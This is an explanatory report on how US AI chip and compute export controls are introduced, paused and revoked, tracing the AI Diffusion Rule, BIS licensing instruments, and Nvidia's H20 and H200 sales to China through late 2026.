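# Designing announced, paused and revised export controls and compute-access rules for AI

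## What is an AI export control, and how can it be changed?

An export control is a legal rule that forbids people to send certain goods, software or technical information abroad without their government's permission. AI export controls mostly cover the chips that train and run AI models, the servers that hold those chips, and the machines used to make the chips. The most important controls are American, because US firms design most of the leading chips and supply much of the software and equipment that chip factories elsewhere depend on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and administers these rules as part of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

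The present system dates from October 7, 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Since then BIS has added rules, delayed them, suspended them, declined to enforce them and removed them. These are different legal acts, and whether a firm may send a waiting shipment can depend on which one BIS has used.

### What a control attaches to

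The basic unit of an export control is the license requirement, which bars anyone from exporting a given item without permission from BIS. How restrictive the requirement is depends largely on the license review policy, the standard officials use to judge applications. Officials may start with a presumption of denial, a presumption of approval, or neither, which is called case-by-case review. The same license requirement can therefore be close to a ban or involve only paperwork and a wait.

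BIS can tie a license requirement to an item, a destination, an end user or an end use. The Commerce Control List sets out the item controls and gives each entry a classification number, which is 3A090 for advanced AI chips. BIS usually combines item and destination, so that a listed item needs a license for certain countries whatever the buyer's purpose. Before November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), advanced AI chips needed a license for about 40 countries. That month BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered companies whose suppliers file reports.

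Many of the rules refer to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relying on TechCrunch, lists China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries in the group. BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China for these purposes and names Macau separately.

End-user controls depend on who the buyer is. The best known is the Entity List, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published in February 1997. It names foreign businesses, research institutions, government bodies and individuals to which exports of specified items need a license, in addition to the EAR's other requirements. A listed company can avoid these restrictions by trading through an unlisted subsidiary. The Affiliates Rule, now suspended, would extend them to firms in which listed parties own at least half, as Kelley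 Drye's *BIS Extends Suspension Of The Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains. For AI chips, BIS also applies a broader test based on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so a Chinese cloud provider that builds a data center in a country with no destination control still needs a license.

End-use controls depend on what the exporter knows. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls*, a section of the EAR, requires a license for a range of chips and computers, including ordinary ones, when the exporter has "knowledge" that they will go into a supercomputer in Macau or a D:5 country. The same chip may not need a license if it is sent to the same city for an office network.

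These controls overlap, so relaxing one can leave a shipment blocked by another. When BIS eased its treatment of some chips for China in January 2026, it had to amend both the section that controls the chips by destination and the section on end uses.

### Goods made outside the United States

Under the foreign direct product rule, a chip can be subject to the EAR without ever entering the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) recounts that the 2022 controls covered chips above a performance threshold if they were the "direct product" of certain US-controlled technology or software, or if they came from a plant whose major equipment was itself such a product. A foundry in Asia that uses American design software and American machines therefore needs a US license to ship such a chip to China. BIS reasoned that few chips above the threshold would escape the rule, because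 they are extremely hard to make without US tools. It added two more rules of this type in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

The license requirement also applies to goods after the first sale. It normally covers re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a single foreign country. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the dispute over whether BIS may also regulate the rental of computing power, which doesn't involve moving any chips.

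### Measuring a chip

To control chips by performance, BIS needs a number that works across manufacturers. It uses total processing performance (TPP), which it defines in a technical note to entry 3A090, the entry that it rewrote in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In simplified form:

TPP = operations per second, in trillions × bit length of each operation

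Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The H100 performs about half as many 16-bit operations, roughly 990 trillion a second, and 990 × 16 gives almost the same score. Multiplying by the bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher merely because it works with coarser numbers. TPP is based on the theoretical peak speed of the chip's design, not on a speed measured on a real task.

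BIS calculates the aggregate TPP of a group of chips by adding up their individual scores. The November 2026 rule on data centers sets a threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. At 15,832 TPP each, that is about 758 H100s, which agrees with The Vanguard USA's figure of about 750.

### Why BIS can act overnight

Most US agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act when they make rules. They publish a proposal, take public comments, publish the final rule, and then normally wait at least 30 days before putting it into effect. People harmed by the rule can ask a court to review it under the same Act.

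Congress exempted BIS from nearly all of this in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4821, the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on notice, comment, delayed effect and court review do not apply to export control functions. The only procedural duty left in section 4821 is that the President must notify one Senate committee and one House committee before any proposed amendment to the EAR and explain its purpose. The section sets no minimum interval between the notice and the amendment.

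The export law that preceded the 2018 Act also had an exemption, but with a statement of congressional intent that section 4821 does not contain. According to the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* section for the earlier law, BIS should, where practicable, first publish its controls as proposals with a meaningful opportunity for comment.

BIS still asks for comments on many of its rules, although the general law on rulemaking does not require it to, and what it does with them varies. In its January 2025 rule on chip foundries, BIS responded to requests for clearer guidance that firms had made in comments on the October 2022 controls and later rules. When it extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule in November 2026, it said it had not considered the comments it had already received and would do so in a later rulemaking.

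### The instruments of change

The table lists the main ways to introduce or change a control. Several rows mention the Federal Register, the US government's official daily journal.

| Instrument | Who can use it | How fast it works | Public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim final rule | BIS | On publication, or even before | Yes, in the Federal Register |
| Effective and compliance dates | BIS, within a rule | Gaps between the two have run from 15 days to a year | Yes |
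| Savings clause | BIS, within a rule | Starts with the rule and lapses after a set period | Yes |
| "Is informed" letter | One senior BIS official, or staff at that official's direction | At once, even by word of mouth | None, unless the recipient discloses it |
| Changed license review policy | BIS, by rule | On publication | Yes for the standard, no for single decisions |
| Announced non-enforcement | Commerce Department | At once | A press release; the regulations stay as they were |
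| Suspension with a return date | BIS, by rule | On publication | Yes, including the date |
| Rescission | BIS, by rule | On publication, though drafting can take many months | Yes |

New AI chip controls are usually issued as an **interim final rule**, which binds while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is still collecting comments. BIS announced *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) on November 15, 2026. Firms had four days to read the rule before it took effect on November 19, and it will have been in force for two months when the comment period closes on January 19, 2027. BIS signs such rules but does not have to write them. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes this one as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's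 security staff.

**Effective date and compliance date.** A rule becomes law on its effective date, and firms must obey it from its compliance date. The two dates are often the same, but BIS can set a later compliance date to give firms time to prepare after the rule becomes law. The December 2024 rule on foreign-made goods took effect on December 2, three days before it appeared in the Federal Register, but Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* notes a compliance date of December 31 for certain items. The foundry rule took effect on January 16, 2025, with a compliance date of January 31. The later date applied only to the text that the rule had changed, and all older requirements remained in force.

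A long gap between a rule taking effect and its compliance date gives the government time to change its mind. The AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, took effect on January 13, 2025. Its main compliance date was May 15, 2025, with a later date of January 15, 2026 for some provisions. The Commerce Department abandoned the rule two days before the May date.

**Savings clause.** A savings clause lets goods already on their way when a new license requirement begins, such as chips at sea or in a customs warehouse, finish shipping under the old rule. In November 2026 BIS allowed 30 days for such goods. The clause did not cover continuing business. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that data centers already serving companies from D:5 countries had a separate term of 90 days to obtain a license.

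**"Is informed" letter.** BIS can also impose a license requirement by notifying one company. Under the supercomputer and chipmaking section of the EAR, it can do this only if there is an unacceptable risk that the goods will reach an end use that the section restricts. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration, or someone acting at that official's direction, may give the notice. If the notice is oral, a written version must follow within two working days.

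The letter binds only its recipient, so competitors with similar products are not bound by it unless they get their own letters. It can also be stricter than a published rule about goods in transit. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) amended the EAR to make clear that a party who receives such a notice while a shipment is on its way may not proceed with it without a license. No other instrument is nearly as fast or as secret, and investors, customers and allied governments may learn of the new control only if the company tells them.

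A government can keep a license requirement but **change its license review policy**, which changes the odds of getting a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a second limit. BIS published it as a final rule on January 15, 2026, without a comment period, and it took effect the same day. Exporters must meet a list of conditions, and BIS may still refuse a license to those that do. BIS expected to receive about 100 more license applications a year after the change, reasoning that firms are more likely to apply when denial is not presumed. A presumption of denial therefore also limits exports by discouraging firms from applying.

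**Announced non-enforcement.** The government can leave a rule in the regulations and announce that it will not punish violations. The Commerce Department did this to the AI Diffusion Rule in a press release of May 13, 2025. Such an announcement is quick to make, but a firm that relies on it has only a statement of intent, because the legal text still forbids what the firm is doing.

It may also require submission to Congress, a step that the department skipped. The Congressional Review Act, a separate law from the Administrative Procedure Act, requires agencies to send each new rule to both houses of Congress and to the head of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, before the rule takes effect. Commerce argued that its press release only opened a process and was not a final action. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026)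 accepted this argument for the planned repeal, on which Commerce had taken no formal step. But it concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a rule that Commerce should have submitted, because the policy was already definite and had in practice lifted firms' licensing duties. The decision came a year after the press release.

In a **suspension with a return date**, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls a stay, the rule remains on the books but does not apply until a stated day. If BIS does nothing, the control returns, whereas under open-ended non-enforcement, doing nothing prolongs the relief. The Affiliates Rule was due to return when its one-year suspension ended on November 9, 2026. BIS filed its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) on the afternoon of November 5 and published it on November 9, moving the end date to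 January 10, 2027. Firms that had to plan for either outcome got four days' public notice of the extension.

Permanent removal of a rule, or **rescission**, requires BIS to publish another rule that deletes its text. BIS did this for the AI Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after the press release. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the deletions, which included the worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, the control on AI model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), two license exceptions and a scheme for approving data centers in advance. BIS can also leave parts of a rule in place. It kept another license exception, for chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so these parts are still law even though the government had rejected the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025.

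## Why was the AI Diffusion Rule never enforced?

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before leaving office. Exporters did not have to comply with most of its requirements for another 120 days, and by then the Trump administration was in office and considered the rule a mistake.

### Who could buy how many chips

Earlier controls had kept even small numbers of advanced chips out of China and a few dozen other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) targeted large numbers of chips anywhere in the world. BIS reasoned that developers can train the most capable AI models only on very large clusters of advanced chips, so controlling where those clusters are located would largely determine who can make such models. It therefore required a license to send advanced AI chips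 to any country, with exceptions for the sales it considered least risky.

BIS sorted countries into three groups. The first was the United States and 18 allies. Companies based there could keep buying without a license if they certified that they would meet certain conditions, one of which was not to rent a company from outside the group enough computing power to train a frontier model. BIS kept its existing near-ban for the second group, the embargoed countries of Group D:5 and Macau. All other countries formed a middle group. It included India, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but also Poland and Portugal, because only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of allies.

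Chips could reach a middle-group country by several routes. The table converts the limits into Nvidia H100s, at 15,832 TPP each.

| Route | Who could use it | Limit in TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception | Any one recipient, with no distributor in between | 26,900,000 a year | About 1,700 |
| Ordinary license | All other buyers in a country together | 790,000,000 for 2025–2027 | About 50,000 |
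| National validated end user | One approved company in one country | 633,000,000 in early 2025, rising to 5,064,000,000 in 2027 | About 40,000, rising to 320,000 |
| Universal validated end user | An approved company based in the United States or an allied country | A share of the company's own total | Depends on the company |

For ordinary licenses, officials would presume approval until a country reached its cap, and refuse applications after that. The United States could double the cap if the country's government gave assurances about protecting the chips.

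Approved companies could get far more processors than unapproved ones. Clifford Chance's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) puts the final limit for national approval at 320,000 processors, more than six times what all the unapproved buyers in a country could get under license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant this difference to induce companies that wanted large clusters to seek approval, which required meeting demanding standards. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) lists ownership, staff, supply chains and cybersecurity among the subjects these standards covered, and includes FedRAMP High, a strict US government security standard for cloud services. BIS set the rising limits so that approved companies would stay about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need.

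A company with universal approval had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and the allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any single country outside them. US companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. A US cloud company that owned the equivalent of one million H100s could have placed up to 250,000 of them in the middle group, with at most 70,000 in India.

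### The control on model weights

The rule also contained the first US export control on AI model weights. BIS required a license to export the weights of a closed model, one whose developer doesn't publish them, if its training had used more than 10^26 computational operations. Officials used the amount of computation as a rough measure of capability and thought better measures might emerge. They would presume denial of license applications for destinations outside the first group. Companies based in the United States or an allied country could still keep weights at their own sites in the middle group if they adopted specified security measures.

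BIS was stricter about weights than about chips because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere at once, which could make a single theft irreversible. It also claimed authority over weights that developers abroad had trained on US-controlled chips. American cloud companies that trained such a model for the US subsidiary of a foreign firm had to ask whether the customer meant to export it, unless the parent company was based in an allied country.

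BIS exempted all models with published weights from the control, along with any closed model less capable than the best published one, since nobody has a reason to steal a weaker model than the one they can download. Each time a developer released a stronger open model, the closed models below its level would also have become exempt. BIS put no new restriction on using a model through an app or a programming interface, so a foreign customer could have kept using a frontier model whose weights it had no right to receive.

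### The 120 days

BIS had no legal duty to delay compliance with the rule, but it chose to do so to give firms time to study the rule and comment first. It cited the Export Control Reform Act, which asks for rules that are "transparent, predictable, and timely". However, comments were due on May 15, 2025, the same day firms were to start complying, so BIS had left itself no time to revise the rule in response to late comments before the compliance date. Goods in transit that day had until June 16 to arrive under the old rules. Some security requirements for approved data centers and for holders of model weights had a compliance date of January 15, 2026.

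Some parts of the rule applied before May. Firms could use the new license exceptions immediately, and BIS planned to count exports against the national caps from January. In principle, if a buyer rushed to import chips in March, they would have counted against its country's cap. But BIS planned to track the caps through the purchase orders attached to license applications, and most exporters to middle-group countries that had been free of controls would not have had to file applications until May. It is therefore unclear how BIS would have counted the early shipments.

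Supporters of the rule could point to evidence of diversion. Bureau of Industry and Security officials cited public reporting that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips they could not buy at home. A worldwide license requirement would have let the government see who was building large clusters and where, and attach security conditions before the chips left. Trade patterns partly supported the concern about diversion. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the top AI chip importers after the United States tightened its controls on China. The article attributes much of this to data centers that rented computing power to Chinese customers. Such renting is a different problem from smuggling, and caps on a country's total imports would have addressed it only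 indirectly.

Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* reports that several prominent US technology firms publicly complained that the rule would hold back American business without addressing the security problem, while other AI companies supported it. US partners and allies also protested, according to Morrison Foerster. The Commerce Department's new leadership adopted both complaints. It said the requirements would have "stifled American innovation" and burdened companies with new paperwork, according to Star Tribune's *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*, and would have damaged US diplomatic relations, according to Mondaq.

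The complaint about paperwork looks like the weakest of these. Most small orders would have fallen under the low-volume exception, and BIS expected the rule to add about 800 filings. That estimate leaves out the sales exporters would have lost once a country reached its cap, and the critics had a better case there. Fifty thousand H100s over three years is not much for a whole country. By early 2026 the Commerce Department was drafting terms for single organizations that wanted 200,000 of a newer and much faster Nvidia chip. A middle-group country with ambitions of that size would have needed Washington to approve particular companies, and friendly governments understandably objected to this dependence when their neighbors did not face it.

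### The announcement of May 13, 2025

Two days before the compliance date, the Commerce Department published a press release calling the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It had told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule, and it promised a formal repeal and a replacement. GAO noticed a difference between the release's two versions that later mattered. Commerce wrote on the web page that it had "announced" a rescission, but in the PDF it wrote that it had "initiated" one.

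Diplomacy, as well as the deadline, probably influenced the timing. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls On "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) notes that President Trump was visiting the Middle East that week, while leaders of several US companies sought to expand their AI investments abroad. Press reports had already linked the repeal to the trip.

Commerce did not also relax its policy toward China that day. It issued three guidance documents, covering the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, smugglers' tactics, and the training of Chinese AI models. The chip controls from before 2025 stayed in force, and BIS indicated that it would read them broadly.

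### Eighteen months on the books

After May 2025, exporters were in roughly the same practical position as before January, although the printed regulations still required a license worldwide. Some provisions of the rule had also written earlier BIS guidance into law, and Morrison Foerster points out that it was unclear whether those provisions still applied.

The US government negotiated with individual buyers instead of imposing national caps. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, drawing partly on Reuters, describes licenses that allowed Nvidia and Cerebras, another American chip designer, to supply Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The licenses reportedly required a dollar of investment in US AI infrastructure for every dollar spent on AI infrastructure in the buyer's own country. Both countries had needed licenses for advanced chips since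 2023, so the government could set such terms without the Diffusion Rule. It had no comparable leverage over countries that only the Diffusion Rule would have covered.

BIS tried to turn this approach into a general rule. On February 26, 2026, it sent a draft to the White House office that reviews regulations, but it withdrew the draft on March 13 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). Under the draft, buyers of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300 chips would have had quick approval. Larger buyers would have needed clearance before applying and would have had to admit American inspectors. Anyone planning for 200,000 or more chips in one country would have needed assurances from that country's government and would have had to invest in the United States.

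The draft had much in common with the rule it was meant to replace, including tiers based on volume and a role for foreign governments' assurances. The investment requirement was new, and Tom's Hardware calculates that it could have doubled buyers' costs. A US official told Reuters that the text was only ever an early draft, although BIS had submitted it for review as a final rule. Its withdrawal left the Diffusion Rule in print with no replacement ready.

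In May 2026, in response to a question from Senator Elizabeth Warren, GAO decided that Commerce should have submitted its non-enforcement policy to Congress. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO compared this with an earlier case, in which the Education Department had, for twelve months, withheld the penalties for missed student loan payments. GAO had treated that policy as a temporary change of procedure because borrowers still owed the money, interest still accrued, and penalties would resume at the end. Commerce, by contrast, had set no date for enforcement to begin and was acting as though the duty to get a license no longer existed. It had also told GAO that its policy would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which helped to show that the policy was more than an internal matter. On this reasoning,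 an agency that wants to relax enforcement without involving Congress takes less legal risk if it sets a fixed grace period during which the legal duty continues.

BIS did not start enforcing the rule after the decision. The law firm Pillsbury said companies were left to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. When BIS repealed the rule in November 2026, it stated that the rule "has never been enforced", as quoted by The Vanguard USA.

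Some companies seem to have taken the lack of enforcement as permission. Chinese firms that could not buy advanced chips appeared to be free to rent them in nearby countries, and operators there built data centers to serve these firms. This business began before 2025, but abandoning the rule removed restrictions that might have limited it. BIS now maintains that some of these arrangements have been illegal under a separate rule since October 2023.

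### What restricts model weights now

The November 2026 rescission ended the special license requirement for model weights, but the broader controls on end users and end uses remain. These can cover technology that has no entry on the control list, so a developer still cannot assume that it may send unpublished weights to a company on the Entity List.

Most of the pressure on foreign developers now comes from limits on computing power. The November 2026 rule limits how much computing power data centers anywhere may provide to companies from embargoed countries, with a threshold less than half the Diffusion Rule's low-volume allowance. It may also affect access to finished models. According to WilmerHale, the license requirement can apply when a data center's customer is acceptable but uses the computing power to train models for, or provide models to, a company in an embargoed country. Exporters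 therefore have to ask about their customers' customers. Under the Diffusion Rule, BIS chose not to restrict the use of models over the internet.

### Deadlines that cross a handover

The 120-day compliance period made the rule easy to abandon. When the new administration made its decision, exporters had not yet had to apply for licenses under the rule, and opponents had spent four months lobbying officials who had not written it. If the compliance date had fallen before January 20, the new officials would have had to dismantle a working system, with applications pending and perhaps some approved data centers that wanted to keep their status. They could still have repealed the rule, since Congress lets BIS change its rules without notice.

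In the same week as the Diffusion Rule, the outgoing administration issued a rule on chip foundries with a compliance date of January 31, after the handover. That rule survived, and BIS tightened it in November 2026. Its 15-day compliance period may have helped, but it was also much narrower than the Diffusion Rule and aimed mainly at keeping chips from China, a goal both administrations shared. It is therefore impossible to tell from these two cases how much the length of the compliance period mattered compared with the content of the rule.

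BIS had published its caps through 2027 so that companies could plan, but the schedule lasted only four months. Companies that waited to see what the new administration would do lost nothing, and they avoided spending money in the spring of 2025 on certifications and applications for approval that turned out to be of little use. This gives exporters a reason to wait the next time an outgoing government sets a deadline for its successor to enforce.

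## What happened when chip sales to China were stopped and then allowed?

Nvidia designed the H20, an AI chip, to sell in China without a license. BIS had tightened its thresholds in October 2023, which restricted the company's two earlier China models, the A800 and H800. The H20's TPP of about 2,400 was well below the new limits and less than a sixth of the H100's. But the H20 had fast memory, which matters a great deal for running trained models.

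### The letter that stopped the H20

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a license to send the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with its memory), its interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips), or a combination of the two. BIS did not change its published thresholds, and the public learned of the new requirement from Nvidia.

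Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion that quarter for H20 stock it could no longer expect to sell and supplies it had already agreed to buy. The charge was so large because a chip company commits to buying supplies long before it sells the chips. According to Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*, lead times for some products have exceeded twelve months, and the company may place component orders that it cannot cancel. A published rule with a compliance period, such as the AI Diffusion Rule's 120 days, would have let Nvidia sell some of this stock, but it would also have let Chinese companies buy all they could before the deadline.

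### Licenses without sales

In July 2025 the US government promised Nvidia licenses to sell the H20 in China, and in August it issued the first ones. Officials said they expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue from licensed sales, but they published no regulation requiring it.

The main obstacle was now in China. After US lawmakers proposed mandatory features for AI chips, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied this but says the episode discouraged customers. In September China's antitrust regulators issued a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the terms on which China approved its takeover of Mellanox, a networking company. They found that it had done so by offering Chinese customers degraded products. Nvidia had degraded the products to comply with US export controls, which exposed it to penalties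 in China.

Nvidia made about $60 million from H20s under the August licenses, and 15% of that would have been $9 million. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, told investors in November 2025 that large orders "never materialized", according to a call summary reposted by climateerinvest (2025). She blamed geopolitics and growing competition in China. If competition was part of the cause, some of the lost sales would not have come back even with both governments' full support.

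### The conditions on the H200

In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100 but more and faster memory. In eight months, the US government had gone from blocking the H20 to allowing a chip with more than six times its computing power.

BIS put the decision into its January 15, 2026 rule on license review. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, only just meets the first limit, so BIS seems to have drawn the line around particular products. The Bureau of Industry and Security attached these main conditions:

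| Condition | What the exporter must show | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Volume cap | China and Macau will receive no more than 50% of the computing power that US customers have received from the same product since its launch | Keep China's computing capacity below that of the United States |
| US supply | Exports will not delay US orders or divert factory capacity from similar or better chips for US users | Stop Chinese demand from holding up American buyers |
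| Independent testing | A US-based laboratory with no stake in the sale will test samples from each shipment in the United States | Confirm that the chips match the application |
| Buyer checks | The buyer has physical security and screens its customers, and has listed remote users from China and seven other countries | Keep military, intelligence and blacklisted users off the chips |
| Trained models | A buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission | Keep the products of training from barred users |

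The volume cap initially allows more sales than it appears to, because it limits a chip's shipments to China to 50% of all US shipments since the product's launch. If US customers had already received two million H200s, an exporter could have applied to send one million to China immediately. After that, the allowance would grow by one chip for every two that US customers received, and it would stop growing once they moved on to newer models. The cap also rules out selling a chip made only for China, as Nvidia did with the H20, because a chip with no US sales has an allowance of zero.

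A company with more orders than it can fill could find the condition on US supply hard to meet. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the H200, has limited capacity, so one could argue that almost any chip it makes for China displaces another product. The exporter has to certify that this isn't the case, and BIS may check the certification by any method it chooses.

Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States. Shipments from abroad still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026). An H200 made in Taiwan therefore has to enter the United States for testing before it can go to China, and its importer owes a 25% tariff when it enters. The government raised tariffs in parallel with BIS's rule, not as part of it, and used the same performance thresholds, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises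 Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### Can the government charge for a license?

The legal basis for the 15% revenue share was weak. The Export Control Reform Act prohibits fees for submitting, processing or considering a license application, and the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports. The government could have argued that Nvidia had agreed to pay, or that a share of later revenue is not a fee for handling an application. But a payment required to get a license is hard to distinguish from a fee, and one set as a percentage of foreign sales also looks like an export tax.

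A tariff avoids the most obvious legal problems because the Constitution allows taxes on imports and Congress has given the president power to set tariffs on national security grounds. A challenger could still argue that this tariff is really an export tax, since H200s bound for China enter the United States only because the license conditions require it. Nvidia's description of the tariff as a result of the inspection requirement supports that reading. But the companies with the best reason to sue depend on the government for their licenses. The Export Control Reform Act also rules out review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual route to court.

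Both charges gave the government a financial interest in approving sales that it restricts for security reasons. Nvidia says it has been unable to pass any of the tariff on to its Chinese customers, so the tariff has reduced its profit margin.

### The Chinese import limits

The week BIS released its rule, Chinese customs officials told their agents that the H200 could not enter the country. NDTV's *China Blocks Nvidia H200 AI Chip Imports Despite US Export Clearance*, citing the Financial Times and Reuters, reports that officials also warned technology companies not to buy the chip unless they had to. The officials did not say whether the ban was permanent. Nvidia had expected more than a million orders, and its suppliers had been working at full capacity for deliveries as early as March. They paused production of parts. On the day BIS posted the rule, Roy's (2026) *Nvidia H200 Chip China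 Export Review Process Eased by the US* noted that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had said China was "rejecting" the H200.

Nvidia received its first H200 license in February, for what it called small amounts. In the first half of fiscal 2027, which ended on July 26, 2026, it took another charge, of $0.4 billion, for excess H200 stock and purchase commitments.

US approvals grew much faster than deliveries. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the United States eventually cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy the H200. *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* (Business Standard) cites House committee data showing that the administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. That is about 18 times the number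 of H100s that all unapproved buyers in a middle-group country could have received over three years under the AI Diffusion Rule. Yet in mid-July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible.

Chinese officials began to relent in July, telling several companies that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models, The Information reported. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for inference, the work of running finished models. In August, ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries under import licenses that China, too, granted case by case. Most of each company's US-licensed allowance, understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally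 reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reports that much of it was to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have the electricity to run the chips.

Licensed sales then rose quickly from a very low base. They had made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to July 26. In the next quarter, which ended on October 25, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China, still only about 2% of its $107.6 billion data center revenue. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that the $2.4 billion covers all licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, and that Nvidia did not give a separate figure for the H200.

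In November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter the mainland. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* attributes the number to two unnamed people. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If Nvidia had sold all these chips in its $2.4 billion quarter, they would have cost only $4,000 each. A year earlier, an eight-chip H200 server was selling for about $300,000 on China's unofficial market. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of the chips as sales, or the estimate is too high. The reported number that did get through is less puzzling, at about 10,000 for each of several large internet companies.

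### Why did Nvidia stop shipping?

On November 17, 2026, Kress, by then interim chief executive, told investors that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. She also said that Nvidia's forecast included no such sales. Nvidia's August forecast had also assumed no data center computing revenue from China, yet the company sold $2.4 billion there in the quarter it covered.

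China's import limits are the simplest explanation for the halt, since there was little point in sending more chips while hundreds of thousands were waiting in Hong Kong. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused deliveries even before the halt, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). But the limits had been in place in some form since January, and sales had just reached their highest level, so something else may have changed in November.

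One possible explanation for the halt is the change in Nvidia's leadership. Jensen Huang, its chief executive and the leading advocate of selling to China, resigned on November 12 after reports of affairs, one with a Chinese executive who US officials say had contact with a Chinese spy agency. Huang denies that the relationship compromised national security. On the day Kress announced the halt, the board created a committee on national security and export controls, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* quotes its chair as saying that the next chief executive would have to handle those issues "very carefully". The US government had also issued its remote access rule the day before the announcement. The rule was aimed at data centers outside China, so it doesn't explain the end of direct sales very well, but it did show that the political mood had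 changed.

WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board reinstated Huang 11 days after he resigned, following lobbying by President Trump. His return should make a resumption more likely if the change of leadership caused the halt, but should make little difference if the Chinese import limits caused it.

### Testing the arguments for and against the sales

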